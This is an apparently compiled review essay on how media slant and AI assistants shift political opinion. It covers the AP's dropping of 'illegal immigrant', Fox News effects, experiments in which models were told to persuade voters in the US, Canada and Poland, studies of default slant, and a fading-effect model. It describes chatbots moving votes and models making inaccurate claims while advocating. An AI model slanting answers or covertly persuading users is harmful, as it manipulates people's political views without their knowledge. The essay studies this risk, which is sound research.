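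Djourelova (2023), in *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, used the ban to test whether wording changes opinions. The term almost disappeared from AP articles, mostly because reporters stopped referring directly to people's legal status. According to the American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023), immigration coverage did not otherwise change in amount, slant or tone. The new wording then spread to local news. *Media persuasion through slanted language*, an earlier version of the study, reports that articles using the term fell by 28% in outlets that relied on the AP, relative to other outlets.

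Djourelova then compared survey answers from before and after the ban in counties whose newspapers relied on the AP to different degrees. Where reliance was one standard deviation higher, support for increasing border security fell by 0.8 points more, about 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. The shift was concentrated among moderates, particularly in places with few immigrants. Opinions on health care and gay marriage did not change, and reliance on Reuters, a rival agency that kept the term until 2014, had no similar effect.

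The ban had no detectable effect on votes or on how people said they would vote. In Djourelova's *Online Appendix* (2023), Republican presidential candidates did about 0.1 points worse, and Republican Senate candidates about 0.5 points better, with each additional standard deviation of reliance on the AP. Both differences could easily be chance. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a shift of a few tenths of a point, about the size of Fox's effect in 2000, but they fit the idea that a small change of opinion on one issue rarely decides a vote.

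The effect on opinion is surprisingly large for such a small difference in wording. Newspapers were dropping the term almost everywhere, and Djourelova's method depends on the extra decline in places that used more AP copy. Her figures imply that one standard deviation more reliance on AP copy reduced the term's share of local articles about immigrants by only one to two percentage points. Readers may be very sensitive to the term, or AP copy may also have reached them through radio, television and websites, in which case the newspaper figures capture only part of the change.

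Djourelova lists five survey experiments that compared "undocumented" with "illegal" as descriptions of immigrants or workers. Three found that "undocumented" reduced hostile or restrictive views, with persuasion rates between 11% and 15%, and two found no effect.

An assistant that consistently prefers one side's term would resemble the AP more than Fox. Readers of a local newspaper had no reason to suspect that a news agency had changed its style guide, and they hadn't chosen the paper for its vocabulary. Over several years, they read the new wording or didn't notice that the old term was missing. The effect on support for border security was still visible in 2017, but the ban remained in force throughout, so this shows the effect of continued exposure rather than how long the effect of a single exposure lasts.

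### Experiments with viewers and readers

Critics can always question whether the accident behind a natural experiment was really random. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two political scientists, removed that doubt by assigning viewers to a channel themselves. They recruited regular Fox viewers who rarely watched CNN. The Columbia Journalism Review (2022) reports that the roughly 800 participants watched an average of about 14 hours of Fox a week, and that 92% were Republicans. In September 2020 the researchers paid more than 300 of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and quizzed them to check that they did. This group watched nearly six hours of CNN a week.

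Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, report that the viewers learned new information and became more moderate. The result matters for persuasion research because the viewers were committed partisans watching a source they had avoided, which made them the people most likely to dismiss what they heard. Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, describes the mechanism that Broockman and Kalla propose, "partisan coverage filtering", in which a network reports facts that suit its side and leaves out those that don't.

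The experiment probably understates the effect of replacing one channel with the other, because the researchers never told participants to stop watching Fox, and some recorded it to watch later, according to Truth or Fiction. But participants watched about 25 hours of CNN in a month, which is far more exposure than the middle assumption for assistants of five political answers in a ten-week campaign. Payment also got people to watch a channel they might otherwise have avoided. Broockman told PolitiFact that partisan channels are powerful partly because their viewers don't want the alternatives.

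The Virginia newspaper experiment found no clear difference between the effects of the liberal Washington Post and the conservative Washington Times. Reviewing an early draft of the study, DellaVigna and Kaplan report that the papers had little detectable effect on readers' knowledge of current events. The follow-up survey reached 1,011 people in a single county. If they were divided equally into three groups, chance alone could produce a gap of about seven points between any two groups. The experiment was therefore far too small to detect an effect like that of Fox in 2000, though it is evidence against a very large effect of newspaper slant.

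### How an assistant differs from a channel

People who watch a partisan channel usually know its slant. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, a voter who shared Fox's political position in 2008 was about 45% more likely to watch Fox than MSNBC, and about three quarters of Fox's regular viewers voted Republican. People mostly choose an assistant for other reasons, such as help with homework or code. When Martin and Yurukoglu removed the preference for like-minded news from their model, the simulated voters no longer split into two camps. The whole population moved to the right, because Fox was further from the centre than its competitors and people of all views now watched it. As a rough guide, this suggests that an assistant with a default slant and a politically mixed audience would produce more net shift and less polarisation than a channel with the same influence on each user.

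A channel also loses influence if its slant drives viewers away. According to the model, by 2008 Fox had moved slightly to the right of the position that would have won Republicans the most votes. Past that position, a stronger slant lost more votes by driving away persuadable liberal viewers than it gained among the viewers who stayed. An assistant's users are less likely to leave over its politics if they depend on it for work, but they also spend far less time using it for politics than Fox's viewers spend watching the channel.

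Whether people know about a slant should matter too. DellaVigna and Kaplan describe a theory in which viewers who know a source's bias subtract it from what they hear and are not persuaded on average. A new source can change votes only until its audience learns how biased it is. The theory predicts that Fox's effect should have shrunk between 2000 and 2004. It did not, although a growing audience could have hidden a decline. Users of an assistant may learn its slant more slowly than viewers learn a channel's. They see a few political answers among many on other subjects, and many may assume that a general-purpose tool is neutral.

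Finally, Fox broadcast the same programmes to everyone, while an assistant can give different answers to Democrats and Republicans. Tailoring answers this way could remove much of the effect on political opponents, which was the largest part of Fox's influence in the model. Three extra minutes of Fox a week in 2008 raised the modelled probability of voting Republican by 1.03 points for a typical Democrat but only 0.45 points for a typical Republican. A left-leaning assistant that moderates its answers for conservatives would give its weakest slant to the users who could move furthest left.

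## Experiments in which assistants were told to persuade

In the largest experiments with AI models, participants talk for a few minutes with a model instructed to persuade them. These conversations are much shorter and more one-sided than exposure to Fox News or the Associated Press, which reached people over months or years. An advocate makes one side's case and answers every objection to it, whereas an assistant with a slight default slant usually presents both sides and gives one of them more room. The effects measured in these experiments are therefore probably much larger than those of an ordinary answer.

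### Three national elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,306 Americans in August and September 2024. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump), exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI model, and then rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned which candidate the model argued for and whether the conversation was about policy or the candidates' personal qualities. They instructed the model to be polite and fact-based, and gave it the participant's first rating and voting plans. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and Poland, with 2,118.

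None of the three experiments included a neutral model, so the figures below are gaps between people who talked to a model told to support one candidate and people who talked to a model told to support the rival. For Canada and Poland, the figures cover the models that had the standard instructions.

| Election | Gap in preference (100-point scale) | Gap in the share who would vote for each candidate |
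|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2.9 points | Harris 3.1 points, Trump 2.2 points |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 points | Carney 8.4 points, Poilievre 9.8 points |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 9.9 points | Trzaskowski 9.5 points, Nawrocki 6.3 points |

Compared with a neutral conversation, one model's average effect would be half of each gap, or about 1.4 points on the American scale and 5 points on the other two. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect".

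News reports often give a larger American figure, which covers only people who talked to a model that backed the candidate they opposed. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris in conversations about policy. The 2.9-point gap covers both candidates' supporters and both kinds of conversation.

According to The Star's *Studies* (2025), Rand said that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their vote. But in their replies to the journal's reviewers, published with *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers describe a change of about ten points among people who had not initially supported the model's candidate. Across all Canadian participants, the pro-Carney model raised Carney's share by 5.0 points. That is still a large effect, and the Canadians were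 judging candidates in their own country's election, unlike the San Diego participants who chose between Australians.

The researchers suggest several reasons why Americans moved less. Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and they had only two main parties to choose from. The American models also had the confusing task of both winning over opponents and discouraging them from voting. The discouragement had no detectable effect on turnout intentions, but a candidate's own supporters rated themselves 2 to 3 points more likely to vote after that candidate's model encouraged them to.

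Less familiar questions produced larger shifts and, as in the ranking experiments, people seem easiest to persuade on choices they know little about. Shortly before the 2024 election, the team tested 501 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 without extreme views, those who talked to a model arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to a model arguing against it. Strong opponents who heard the case for legalisation ended up 14.8 points more supportive than similar people in a control group.

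The American conversations changed preferences between Harris and Trump but not how warmly participants felt towards either party, so a single conversation about the two candidates may have little effect on other races. The Canadian conversations, however, shifted feelings towards the parties by 2 to 4 points. Fox News did affect other races, helping Republican candidates it hardly mentioned.

### What remained after several weeks

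Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,936 of the Americans again, on average 41 days later, and estimate that about a third of the effect remained. They base this on a comparison of people with the same starting rating. Those who had moved ten points further than others right after the conversation were, on average, 3.4 points further along at the follow-up.

With that method, random error can look like a lasting effect. If the conversations changed nothing and each rating were a stable opinion plus a small random error, the best prediction of someone's third rating would be roughly the average of her first two. The calculation would then show about half of the immediate "change" lasting. The researchers tested their method on simulated data, but their simulated starting ratings contained no random error.

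Comparing the two randomly assigned groups directly avoids the problem. Lin and colleagues did this and found that 26% of the original gap remained, or about three quarters of a point, which they could not distinguish from zero. The sample was too small to detect a gap of that size reliably, so the result is compatible with a third of the effect surviving or with none of it.

Chen and colleagues provide firmer evidence of persistence, because their randomly assigned groups still clearly differed after five weeks. But their carry-over rate of 57% was for the average of three questions about immigrants' benefits. On the college tuition question alone, the share in favour was about 13 points higher immediately and 5 points higher at the follow-up, a carry-over rate of about 38%.

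### Facts and accuracy

In Canada and Poland, some models were told to persuade without facts or evidence. With that instruction, the gap between the rival models fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Telling the Polish models not to tailor their arguments to the participant made no detectable difference, and neither did removing all advice on how to persuade. A model told only to win people over used much the same methods, including plenty of facts, as one with detailed instructions.

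One of the journal's reviewers objected that the instructions for the no-facts models also banned critical thinking and reasoned argument. The resulting messages were vague, and one compared Carney to a captain steering a ship through rough water. These models may therefore have been less persuasive partly because their arguments were worse overall, not just because they lacked facts.

A much larger study, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in the journal *Science* in December 2025, also suggests that information is important to persuasion. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, by Vargiu and Nai (2025), who also reviewed the election experiments, summarises its results. Nearly 77,000 people had more than 91,000 conversations with 19 models about 707 political issues. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Additional training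 for persuasion had a larger effect, making some models up to 50% more persuasive. The researchers estimated that a model with every advantage combined could shift opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

The models that included the most information were the most persuasive but also made the most errors, probably because a model pressed for more facts runs out of accurate ones. Rand, who worked on both studies, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth. The election experiments support this. Models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, but the pro-Trump model was no more persuasive than the pro-Harris one. Default slant usually works through accurate but selective answers, which could therefore persuade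 as well as answers containing errors.

Asking for more facts doesn't always make an assistant more persuasive, though. In the Science study, an instruction to rely on information was the best of eight strategies, beating a plain instruction to persuade by 2.3 points. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same wording with newer models and found no overall advantage. The instruction raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. The findings are compatible if models already use facts when they argue, because removing those facts would weaken the argument, while demanding more may displace other effective techniques.

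### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Many messages have large effects in surveys when people have to pay attention to them, so a large effect from a chatbot doesn't show that AI is unusually persuasive. Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with human messages in the same experiments. In the first, 5,198 people either watched an unrelated video, watched a three-minute video of a teacher talking about undocumented students who couldn't afford college, or discussed the issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The teacher raised support for immigrants' benefits by 0.349 points on a five-point scale, almost as much as the chatbot's 0.363, and the two effects were still nearly equal five weeks later. The chatbot's effect was the same whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human.

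The second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The topics were immigration, transgender people's access to restrooms, and the minimum wage. Although the conversations with the chatbot were several times as long as the advertisements, both won over the same share of people, and the advertisements did slightly better on the five-point scale.

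The newer models did better. In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le tested four models on 12,988 people. On immigration, the models raised support for their side by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. The minimum wage comparison, 13.6 points against 5.9, is less reliable because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used the result from the earlier study instead. Adjusting for differences between the samples lowered that result from 9.7 to 5.9 points, but the models' effect was larger than either figure.

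In November 2025 they tested four models on another 6,157 people, and this time the models always argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows the effect on the share of people holding the position the model argued for, compared with a placebo.

| Model | Both directions | Towards the liberal position | Towards the conservative position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 points | 26.2 points | 11.8 points |
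| GPT-5 | 15.6 points | 20.9 points | 11.9 points |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 points | 20.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 points | 16.9 points | 7.9 points |

Because every participant started on the other side, these figures are close to persuasion rates for a single conversation, measured within minutes. They overlap with the 3% to 28% range for Fox News, but the Fox figures describe votes cast on election day.

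All four models moved people further towards the liberal position than towards the conservative one. The two columns cover different people, since only opponents of a policy heard the case for it, so conservatives who take paid online surveys may be easier to persuade on these two issues. If the difference instead came from the models, a left-leaning slant would have more effect than an equally strong right-leaning one.

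Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the improvement over earlier models to gains in general ability. Their experiments included none of the earlier study's models, so the comparison is across different samples and times. The newer models also wrote much more, which could account for part of the improvement. The median conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot in August and 757 in November, compared with 258 and 281 in the earlier experiments.

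### Why everyday effects could be smaller

Most participants belonged to online panels that paid them to take surveys. A reviewer of the election experiments warned that people willing to chat with an AI for several minutes may be unusually open to its arguments. The researchers agreed, and in an exploratory analysis they found larger effects among people who trusted AI and smaller ones among people more involved in politics. Chen and colleagues found that paid participants engaged more with the chatbot than people who came to it through advertisements on social media. They also asked 12 experts how much of a video advertisement's effect in a survey would carry over to ordinary life. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%.

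Accounts differ on whether participants in the election experiments knew that the model would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) reports that they did. The researchers told reviewers that they had described the AI to participants as "neutral and non-judgemental" and said the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. That description may have made people less guarded, so the experiments can't show how voters would react to a chatbot openly working for a campaign. Many people probably think of ordinary assistants in a similar way, but an ordinary assistant doesn't spend three rounds arguing for one candidate.

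The conversations also focused on a single topic, and participants answered questions about it immediately afterwards. In Canada and Poland, participants discussed the policy they considered most important. Vargiu and Nai point out that outside an experiment, voters hear competing messages and can ignore sources they dislike.

Nobody measured actual votes. The researchers told participants the experiment's purpose before the American election to avoid influencing it. Another reviewer pointed out that someone moving from 100 to 98 on a preference scale will still vote the same way. Asking about voting intentions partly addresses this objection, but people may say they would switch and then not do it.

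### Why they could be larger

The main election experiments each tested a single conversation, which lasted about eight minutes in the United States. People use assistants for years, and Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them. Someone who has relied on an assistant for medical advice and help at work might believe its account of a tax proposal more readily than a survey participant believes an unfamiliar chatbot.

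The models are also out of date. The newest in any of these experiments, Gemini 3, dates from November 2025, and developers have released several generations since. If persuasiveness has kept rising with model size and ability, current models would have larger effects when told to persuade. Their ordinary answers would not necessarily have larger effects, because a more capable model could also be better at giving a balanced account.

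None of the experiments varied how one-sided the model was, so they can't show how quickly the effect shrinks as advocacy weakens into a slight lean. Suppose an answer gives 60% of its space to one side and 40% to the other. If the effect is proportional to the difference, it would be a fifth of the effect of a completely one-sided answer, or about 1 point on the Canadian preference scale instead of 5. The effect could be close to zero if the opposing arguments let readers correct for the imbalance, or more than a fifth if readers are less sceptical of an answer that looks balanced.

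## Experiments on assistants' ordinary slant

A few experiments have tested models that nobody told to take a side. These models' effects on political opinion range from roughly zero to 0.14 SD. When researchers add the slant, the effects are mostly larger, reaching about half an SD or more on unfamiliar topics.

### Default summaries compared with Wikipedia

The history experiment by Shu and colleagues provides the clearest measurement of default slant. Readers of GPT-4o's default summaries of a strike and a student protest ended up 0.14 SD more liberal than readers of Wikipedia's. Two other groups read summaries that GPT-4o wrote after the researchers gave it liberal or conservative opinions to adopt. Compared with Wikipedia's, the liberal summaries left readers 0.28 SD more liberal and the conservative ones 0.13 SD more conservative. The default slant therefore had about half the effect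 of a deliberate liberal slant. All the summaries were factually accurate accounts of events, so this ratio may not hold for a model arguing for one side.

Both groups read about the same two events, so the difference comes from which facts each account includes and how it frames them, not from learning about the events. But Wikipedia may not be neutral. The 0.14 SD gap understates how far left GPT-4o's summaries lean if Wikipedia's accounts also lean left, and overstates it if they lean right. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it can't show whether Wikipedia's accounts also shifted their readers' opinions.

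The estimate is imprecise. If the four groups were equal in size, its 95% interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.27 SD. Shu and colleagues also found no clear effect of the default summaries when they analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, and a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each of the three. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but since this one was not clear in any of them, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its exact size.

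After reading the summaries, participants answered questions about strikes and school curricula. Their opinions on taxes or a candidate would probably have moved less. But GPT-4o also tended to write liberal-framed summaries of other, similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, even without Shu and colleagues' instruction in the main experiment to act as a historian and teacher. Newer models may be less slanted, since OpenAI reports lower bias scores for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o.

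### Open discussions of policy

People who use an assistant ask their own questions and reply to its answers. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) came closer to this kind of use, with 4,088 Americans and six models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of the participants, chosen at random, discussed a policy area such as tax reform or voting rules with a model that had not been told to persuade them. The rest talked to a model about travel.

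The policy discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of participants said afterwards that they had changed their views. On the political questions, the typical rating moved by 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This figure counts movement in either direction and is inflated by the random variation that appears whenever people answer the same question twice, so it can't be used to estimate net shift.

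Average opinion on the 65 proposals tended to move the same way as it had in earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens discusses policies after reading balanced material and questioning experts. The travel group showed no such pattern. Much of the movement may therefore have come from learning about the policies. A slight lean could still have added to it, because opinion can move as it does among informed citizens and also be pushed to one side overall.

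The six models had similar effects, although other tests found large differences in slant between the same companies' products. This is weak evidence that those differences don't matter, because only about 43 people discussed each of the 12 policy areas with each model, too few to detect a difference of a tenth of an SD. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average opinions did not change detectably either, so there was no clear sign of the polarisation that user-aligned slant would produce.

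### Five exchanges about Biden and Trump

An earlier experiment, *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), measured registered voters' preferences between candidates in May and June 2024, when Joe Biden was still the expected Democratic candidate. Each of 695 participants had five exchanges about Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. Biden's lead in this sample grew from 0.7 percentage points before the conversations to 4.6 afterwards.

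The change came from a small number of people. Biden's supporters rose from 317 to 333 and Trump's fell from 312 to 301, while the rest favoured neither. Only five people switched candidates, all from Trump to Biden. The largest movement was among the 66 people who started exactly neutral, of whom 16 ended up leaning towards Biden and two towards Trump.

The widening from 0.7 to 4.6 points is a change in AI users' own answers, so it doesn't separate the models' influence from the effect of spending several minutes thinking about the candidates. One participant said writing down their thoughts had made them more confident in their position. Potter and colleagues therefore added a control group of 240 people who wrote about the candidates' policies without AI. Compared with this group, talking to a model moved preferences towards Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, depending on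 the model.

The first 300 people who talked to a model took part in May, but nobody joined the control group until June, so assignment to the groups was not random across the whole sample. This flaw probably matters little, because the groups started with similar preferences and each person gave both ratings in a single session.

Potter and colleagues don't report the effect in standard deviations, but their counts imply an SD of about 43 points. The SD is this large because more than two thirds of the AI users began by giving one candidate all 100 points. The effect is therefore 0.04 to 0.05 SD, about a third of the effect of the default summaries in the history experiment. Most voters already had firm views of Biden and Trump, while few readers can have had firm views of the Seattle strike.

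The models' slant was probably stronger than usual because their instructions required every response to include the model's "own subjective thoughts" on the candidates' policies, though nobody told them to favour Biden. ChatGPT is ordinarily more reserved, and in the Princeton study it almost never openly endorsed a candidate. The effect in this experiment was still at least as large as the 1.4 points implied by the American experiment in which Lin and colleagues told models to campaign for a candidate. Sampling error could explain why the weaker slant appears to have had the larger effect.

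Stronger slant did not always persuade more people. Llama 3 gave the most pro-Biden answers and moved neutral participants furthest, from 50% to 57% for Biden, but it raised Biden's average share among Trump supporters by only 0.8 points, compared with about 3.4 for the other two models. Some Trump supporters complained that the AI sounded like a Democrat. Overall, 58 of the 312 Trump supporters moved towards Biden and 15 moved further towards Trump. An estimate that assumes each extra unit of slant adds equal persuasion would miss this resistance.

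### Slant that researchers added

Researchers can set the direction and strength of the slant by writing it into a model's instructions. This makes an effect easier to detect, but the resulting slant is stronger than most users would encounter.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested AI summaries on search results pages, the format that reaches the most people. The 2,004 participants viewed mock results pages about disputed health issues, each with a summary that stressed benefits, a summary that stressed harms, or no summary. Compared with no summary, the summaries moved attitudes 0.25 to 0.27 SD toward the side they stressed. Support for related policies moved by 0.23 SD after a summary about harms but only 0.04 SD after one about benefits, which could easily be chance. A person can come to see a product as riskier without wanting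 the government to restrict it, so an effect on attitudes may overstate the effect on policy preferences.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared liberal and conservative models with a neutral version of the same system. About 300 Democrats and Republicans gave their opinions on two obscure political topics, discussed them with a randomly assigned model, and then gave their opinions again. One topic was covenant marriage, which is harder to end by divorce than ordinary marriage. Most people used the model much like a search engine, and about 81% of opening messages asked what the topic was.

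*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the study, reports the results as log-odds, which can be divided by 1.81 to approximate effects in standard deviations (SD). On topics that conservatives usually support, the liberal model reduced support by about 0.45 SD among members of both parties. The conservative model raised it by about 0.5 SD among Democrats and had no clear effect on Republicans, who may have already agreed. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative model reduced support by about 0.8 SD in both parties. These SDs describe the spread of changes in opinion, which is probably smaller than the spread of opinions themselves, so the effects look larger than they would in the history experiment's units.

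The liberal model had no detectable effect on the topics that liberals usually support, because the neutral model had already moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left on them. Fisher and colleagues suggest that this left little room for further movement. The neutral model may have kept a lean despite its instructions, or a plain description of these policies may have made them attractive. In either case, a study that compared the liberal model with no conversation would have attributed the whole shift to the liberal model's slant.

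In a second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing spare money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They drafted a budget, received the model's comments and revised it. Democrats who worked with the conservative model moved about 8 percentage points of the budget from education and welfare to safety and veterans. Republicans who worked with the liberal model moved about as much in the opposite direction. Nearly half asked for the model's opinion, so part of the effect comes from taking advice they had requested. The partisan models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one and differed mainly in how they framed the issues, which is also how default slant works.

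### Suggestions while writing

People also use AI to write about politics, for instance in letters to representatives or social media posts. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied this in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants wrote a short essay on a public issue while a model, which the researchers had instructed to favour one side, suggested ways to continue their sentences. They could accept each suggestion by pressing a key (Dolan 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

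In the first experiment, on standardised tests in education, people who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The reports give no SD, but if it was between 1 and 1.25 points, the effect was roughly 0.4 to 0.5 SD. Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less, so interacting with the suggestions had an effect beyond the information in them.

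About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggestions, but they also moved towards the model's position. Participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so this group may have differed from the rest to begin with. The result still suggests that rejecting a model's wording doesn't fully protect a writer from its ideas.

The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier. Participants who saw slanted suggestions moved from their original positions, while those who wrote alone did not. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reported the same kind of shift in an earlier experiment, in which 1,506 people wrote essays about whether social media is good for society.

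Writers may be unusually open to this influence because the model interrupts their own search for arguments. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people using such a tool evaluate and develop the ideas on the screen instead of recalling ideas from memory. People may also adjust their opinions to match what they have just written. The experiments were not designed to separate these explanations. Their suggestions consistently favoured one side, so the results show that the format is powerful but do not measure how much an ordinary writing assistant changes opinions.

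### Noticing the slant, and being warned about it

According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the people who received slanted writing suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift in participants' views.

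In the experiments by Fisher and colleagues, about two thirds of the people who talked to a partisan model recognised that it was biased, but it influenced them about as much as it influenced those who did not. People who said they knew more about AI than most were somewhat less affected in a few of the comparisons. The groups were small, so the experiments could have missed a moderate benefit from noticing the bias.

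Warnings worked better against models that researchers had told to persuade. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT argued against people's misconceptions about economics, and it was less persuasive when the researchers had first told participants that its training data favoured the opposing party. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a short general warning helped. Perhaps people can more easily discount an argument that plainly comes from the AI than one they have worked into their own essay.

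Users get no specific warning about an assistant's default slant, and many don't suspect it. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 survey, 62% of those who had used chatbots for political information considered them politically neutral. The experiments that gave no warning are therefore the better guide to ordinary use.

### Learning more and moving to one side

The same institute also tested whether chatbots misinform voters and found little sign that they do. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked British participants how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model), and answered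 again. The other two topics showed how much answers changed without research.

Among the 1,147 people in the main experiment, doing research increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones by almost the same amount in both groups. Chatbot users also finished slightly sooner. Taylor and Richey found a similar pattern in the United States in *AI chatbots and political learning*. People who used ChatGPT to research crime rates and vaccine safety learned more than people with no outside help, and about as much as people who used Google.

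An answer can improve someone's knowledge and still move her to one side. Suppose there are ten relevant facts about a proposed charge for driving in a city centre, five in favour and five against. One reader learns four favourable facts and one unfavourable one from an assistant. Another learns two favourable facts and three unfavourable ones from a search. Both would score equally on a test of all ten, but the first now has a much stronger case for the charge. A knowledge test checks whether beliefs are true, so it can't detect slant that comes from which true facts an assistant includes.

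A shift to one side also isn't proof of slant, because the facts may favour that side. If most of the ten facts supported the charge, even a complete and balanced account would make it more popular.

Luettgau and colleagues found effects on both participants' knowledge and their political views. After researching a topic with a chatbot or search engine, participants agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, by roughly 0.06 SD each. The shift was nearly the same for both tools, differing by about 0.01 SD (interval about −0.03 to 0.04). The experiment therefore found no sign that the chatbots were more slanted than the search results, but it can't show whether both sources leaned left or the facts favoured progressive positions.

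This result is hard to reconcile with the history experiment, which found an effect of 0.14 SD, well outside that interval. The two experiments used different comparisons and topics, which may explain the difference. GPT-4o's account of a strike could be to the left of Wikipedia's even if its answers about immigration have much the same effect as the websites people find by searching. The British participants also chose their own questions and could look for both sides. The British experiment's comparison is more relevant to estimating what changes when people switch from searching to asking an assistant. However, it tested models from 2024, and many search engines now show AI summaries, so searching today often involves AI too.

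In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to persuade users or to support their existing beliefs. Neither instruction changed the average results, but the persuasive model argued for a randomly chosen side, so it could have moved people in opposite directions that cancelled out in the average.

### The effects compared

The table lists effects on opinions, starting with the slant closest to ordinary use. It leaves out the policy discussions in *DeliberationBench*, which measured movement in either direction. The SDs for Potter, Luettgau, Fisher and the writing assistants are approximate conversions. All the studies measured opinions shortly after exposure, so none shows how long the effect of ordinary slant lasts.

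| Study | Strength of slant | Comparison | Effect in SD | Later follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Default | Internet search | 0.01 | None |
| Shu and colleagues | Default | Wikipedia | 0.14 | None |
| Potter and colleagues | Model's own views required, no side assigned | Writing without AI | 0.04 to 0.05 | None |
| Shu and colleagues | Factual summary with an assigned slant | Wikipedia | 0.28 (liberal), 0.13 (conservative) | None |
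| Xu and colleagues | Summary stressing one side | Same search page without a summary | 0.25 to 0.27 | None |
| Fisher and colleagues | Partisan model | Neutral model | 0 to 0.8, in SDs of opinion change | None |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues (reported by Dolan) | One-sided writing suggestions | Writing without AI | 0.4 to 0.5 | None |

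## How effects build up over repeated use and spread between people

The experiments with language models mostly measured opinions once, within minutes of a single answer or conversation, but many people use an assistant for years. If someone asked about the same political issue every week, and each answer moved her half a point on a 100-point scale, multiplying by 52 would give a shift of 26 points in a year, enough to turn a mild opponent of a policy into a supporter. That calculation assumes that the effect of each answer lasts all year and that the last answer moves her as far as the first. It also leaves out any effect on the friends she talks to, who may never use an assistant themselves.

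### Adding up effects that fade

A simple model allows for fading by carrying over only part of each week's shift to the next:

S_t = r × S_(t−1) + b

S_t is the total shift just after the answer in week t, b is the shift that one new answer adds, and r is the weekly carry-over rate. The total is b after the first answer, b + rb after the second and b + rb + r²b after the third. It stops growing when the amount that fades each week, (1 − r) × S, equals the amount that a new answer adds. Setting the two equal gives the long-run level:

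S = b / (1 − r)

Repeated use therefore multiplies the effect of one answer by 1/(1 − r), where r is the fraction of the shift that survives each week. The multiplier is 2 if half the shift survives and 10 if nine tenths does. The shift grows without limit only if r is 1, as in the 26-point calculation.

Follow-up surveys measure how much of an effect remains after several weeks, and the weekly retention rate r can be calculated from that. If one third remains after 30 days, or about 4.3 weeks, then r^4.3 = 1/3, so r is about 0.77. The multiplier is then about 4.4, and the weekly half-point shifts add up to 2.2 points instead of 26. In the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, the effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 scale points over five weeks, which gives a weekly rate of about 0.89, a multiplier of 9.3 and a long-run shift of 4.7 points.

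Other experiments fall mostly between these two cases. Lin and colleagues estimated that a third of their effect on American voters remained after 41 days, which implies slower fading than if a third had remained after 30 days. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier version of the *Science* study of nearly 77,000 people, reports that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

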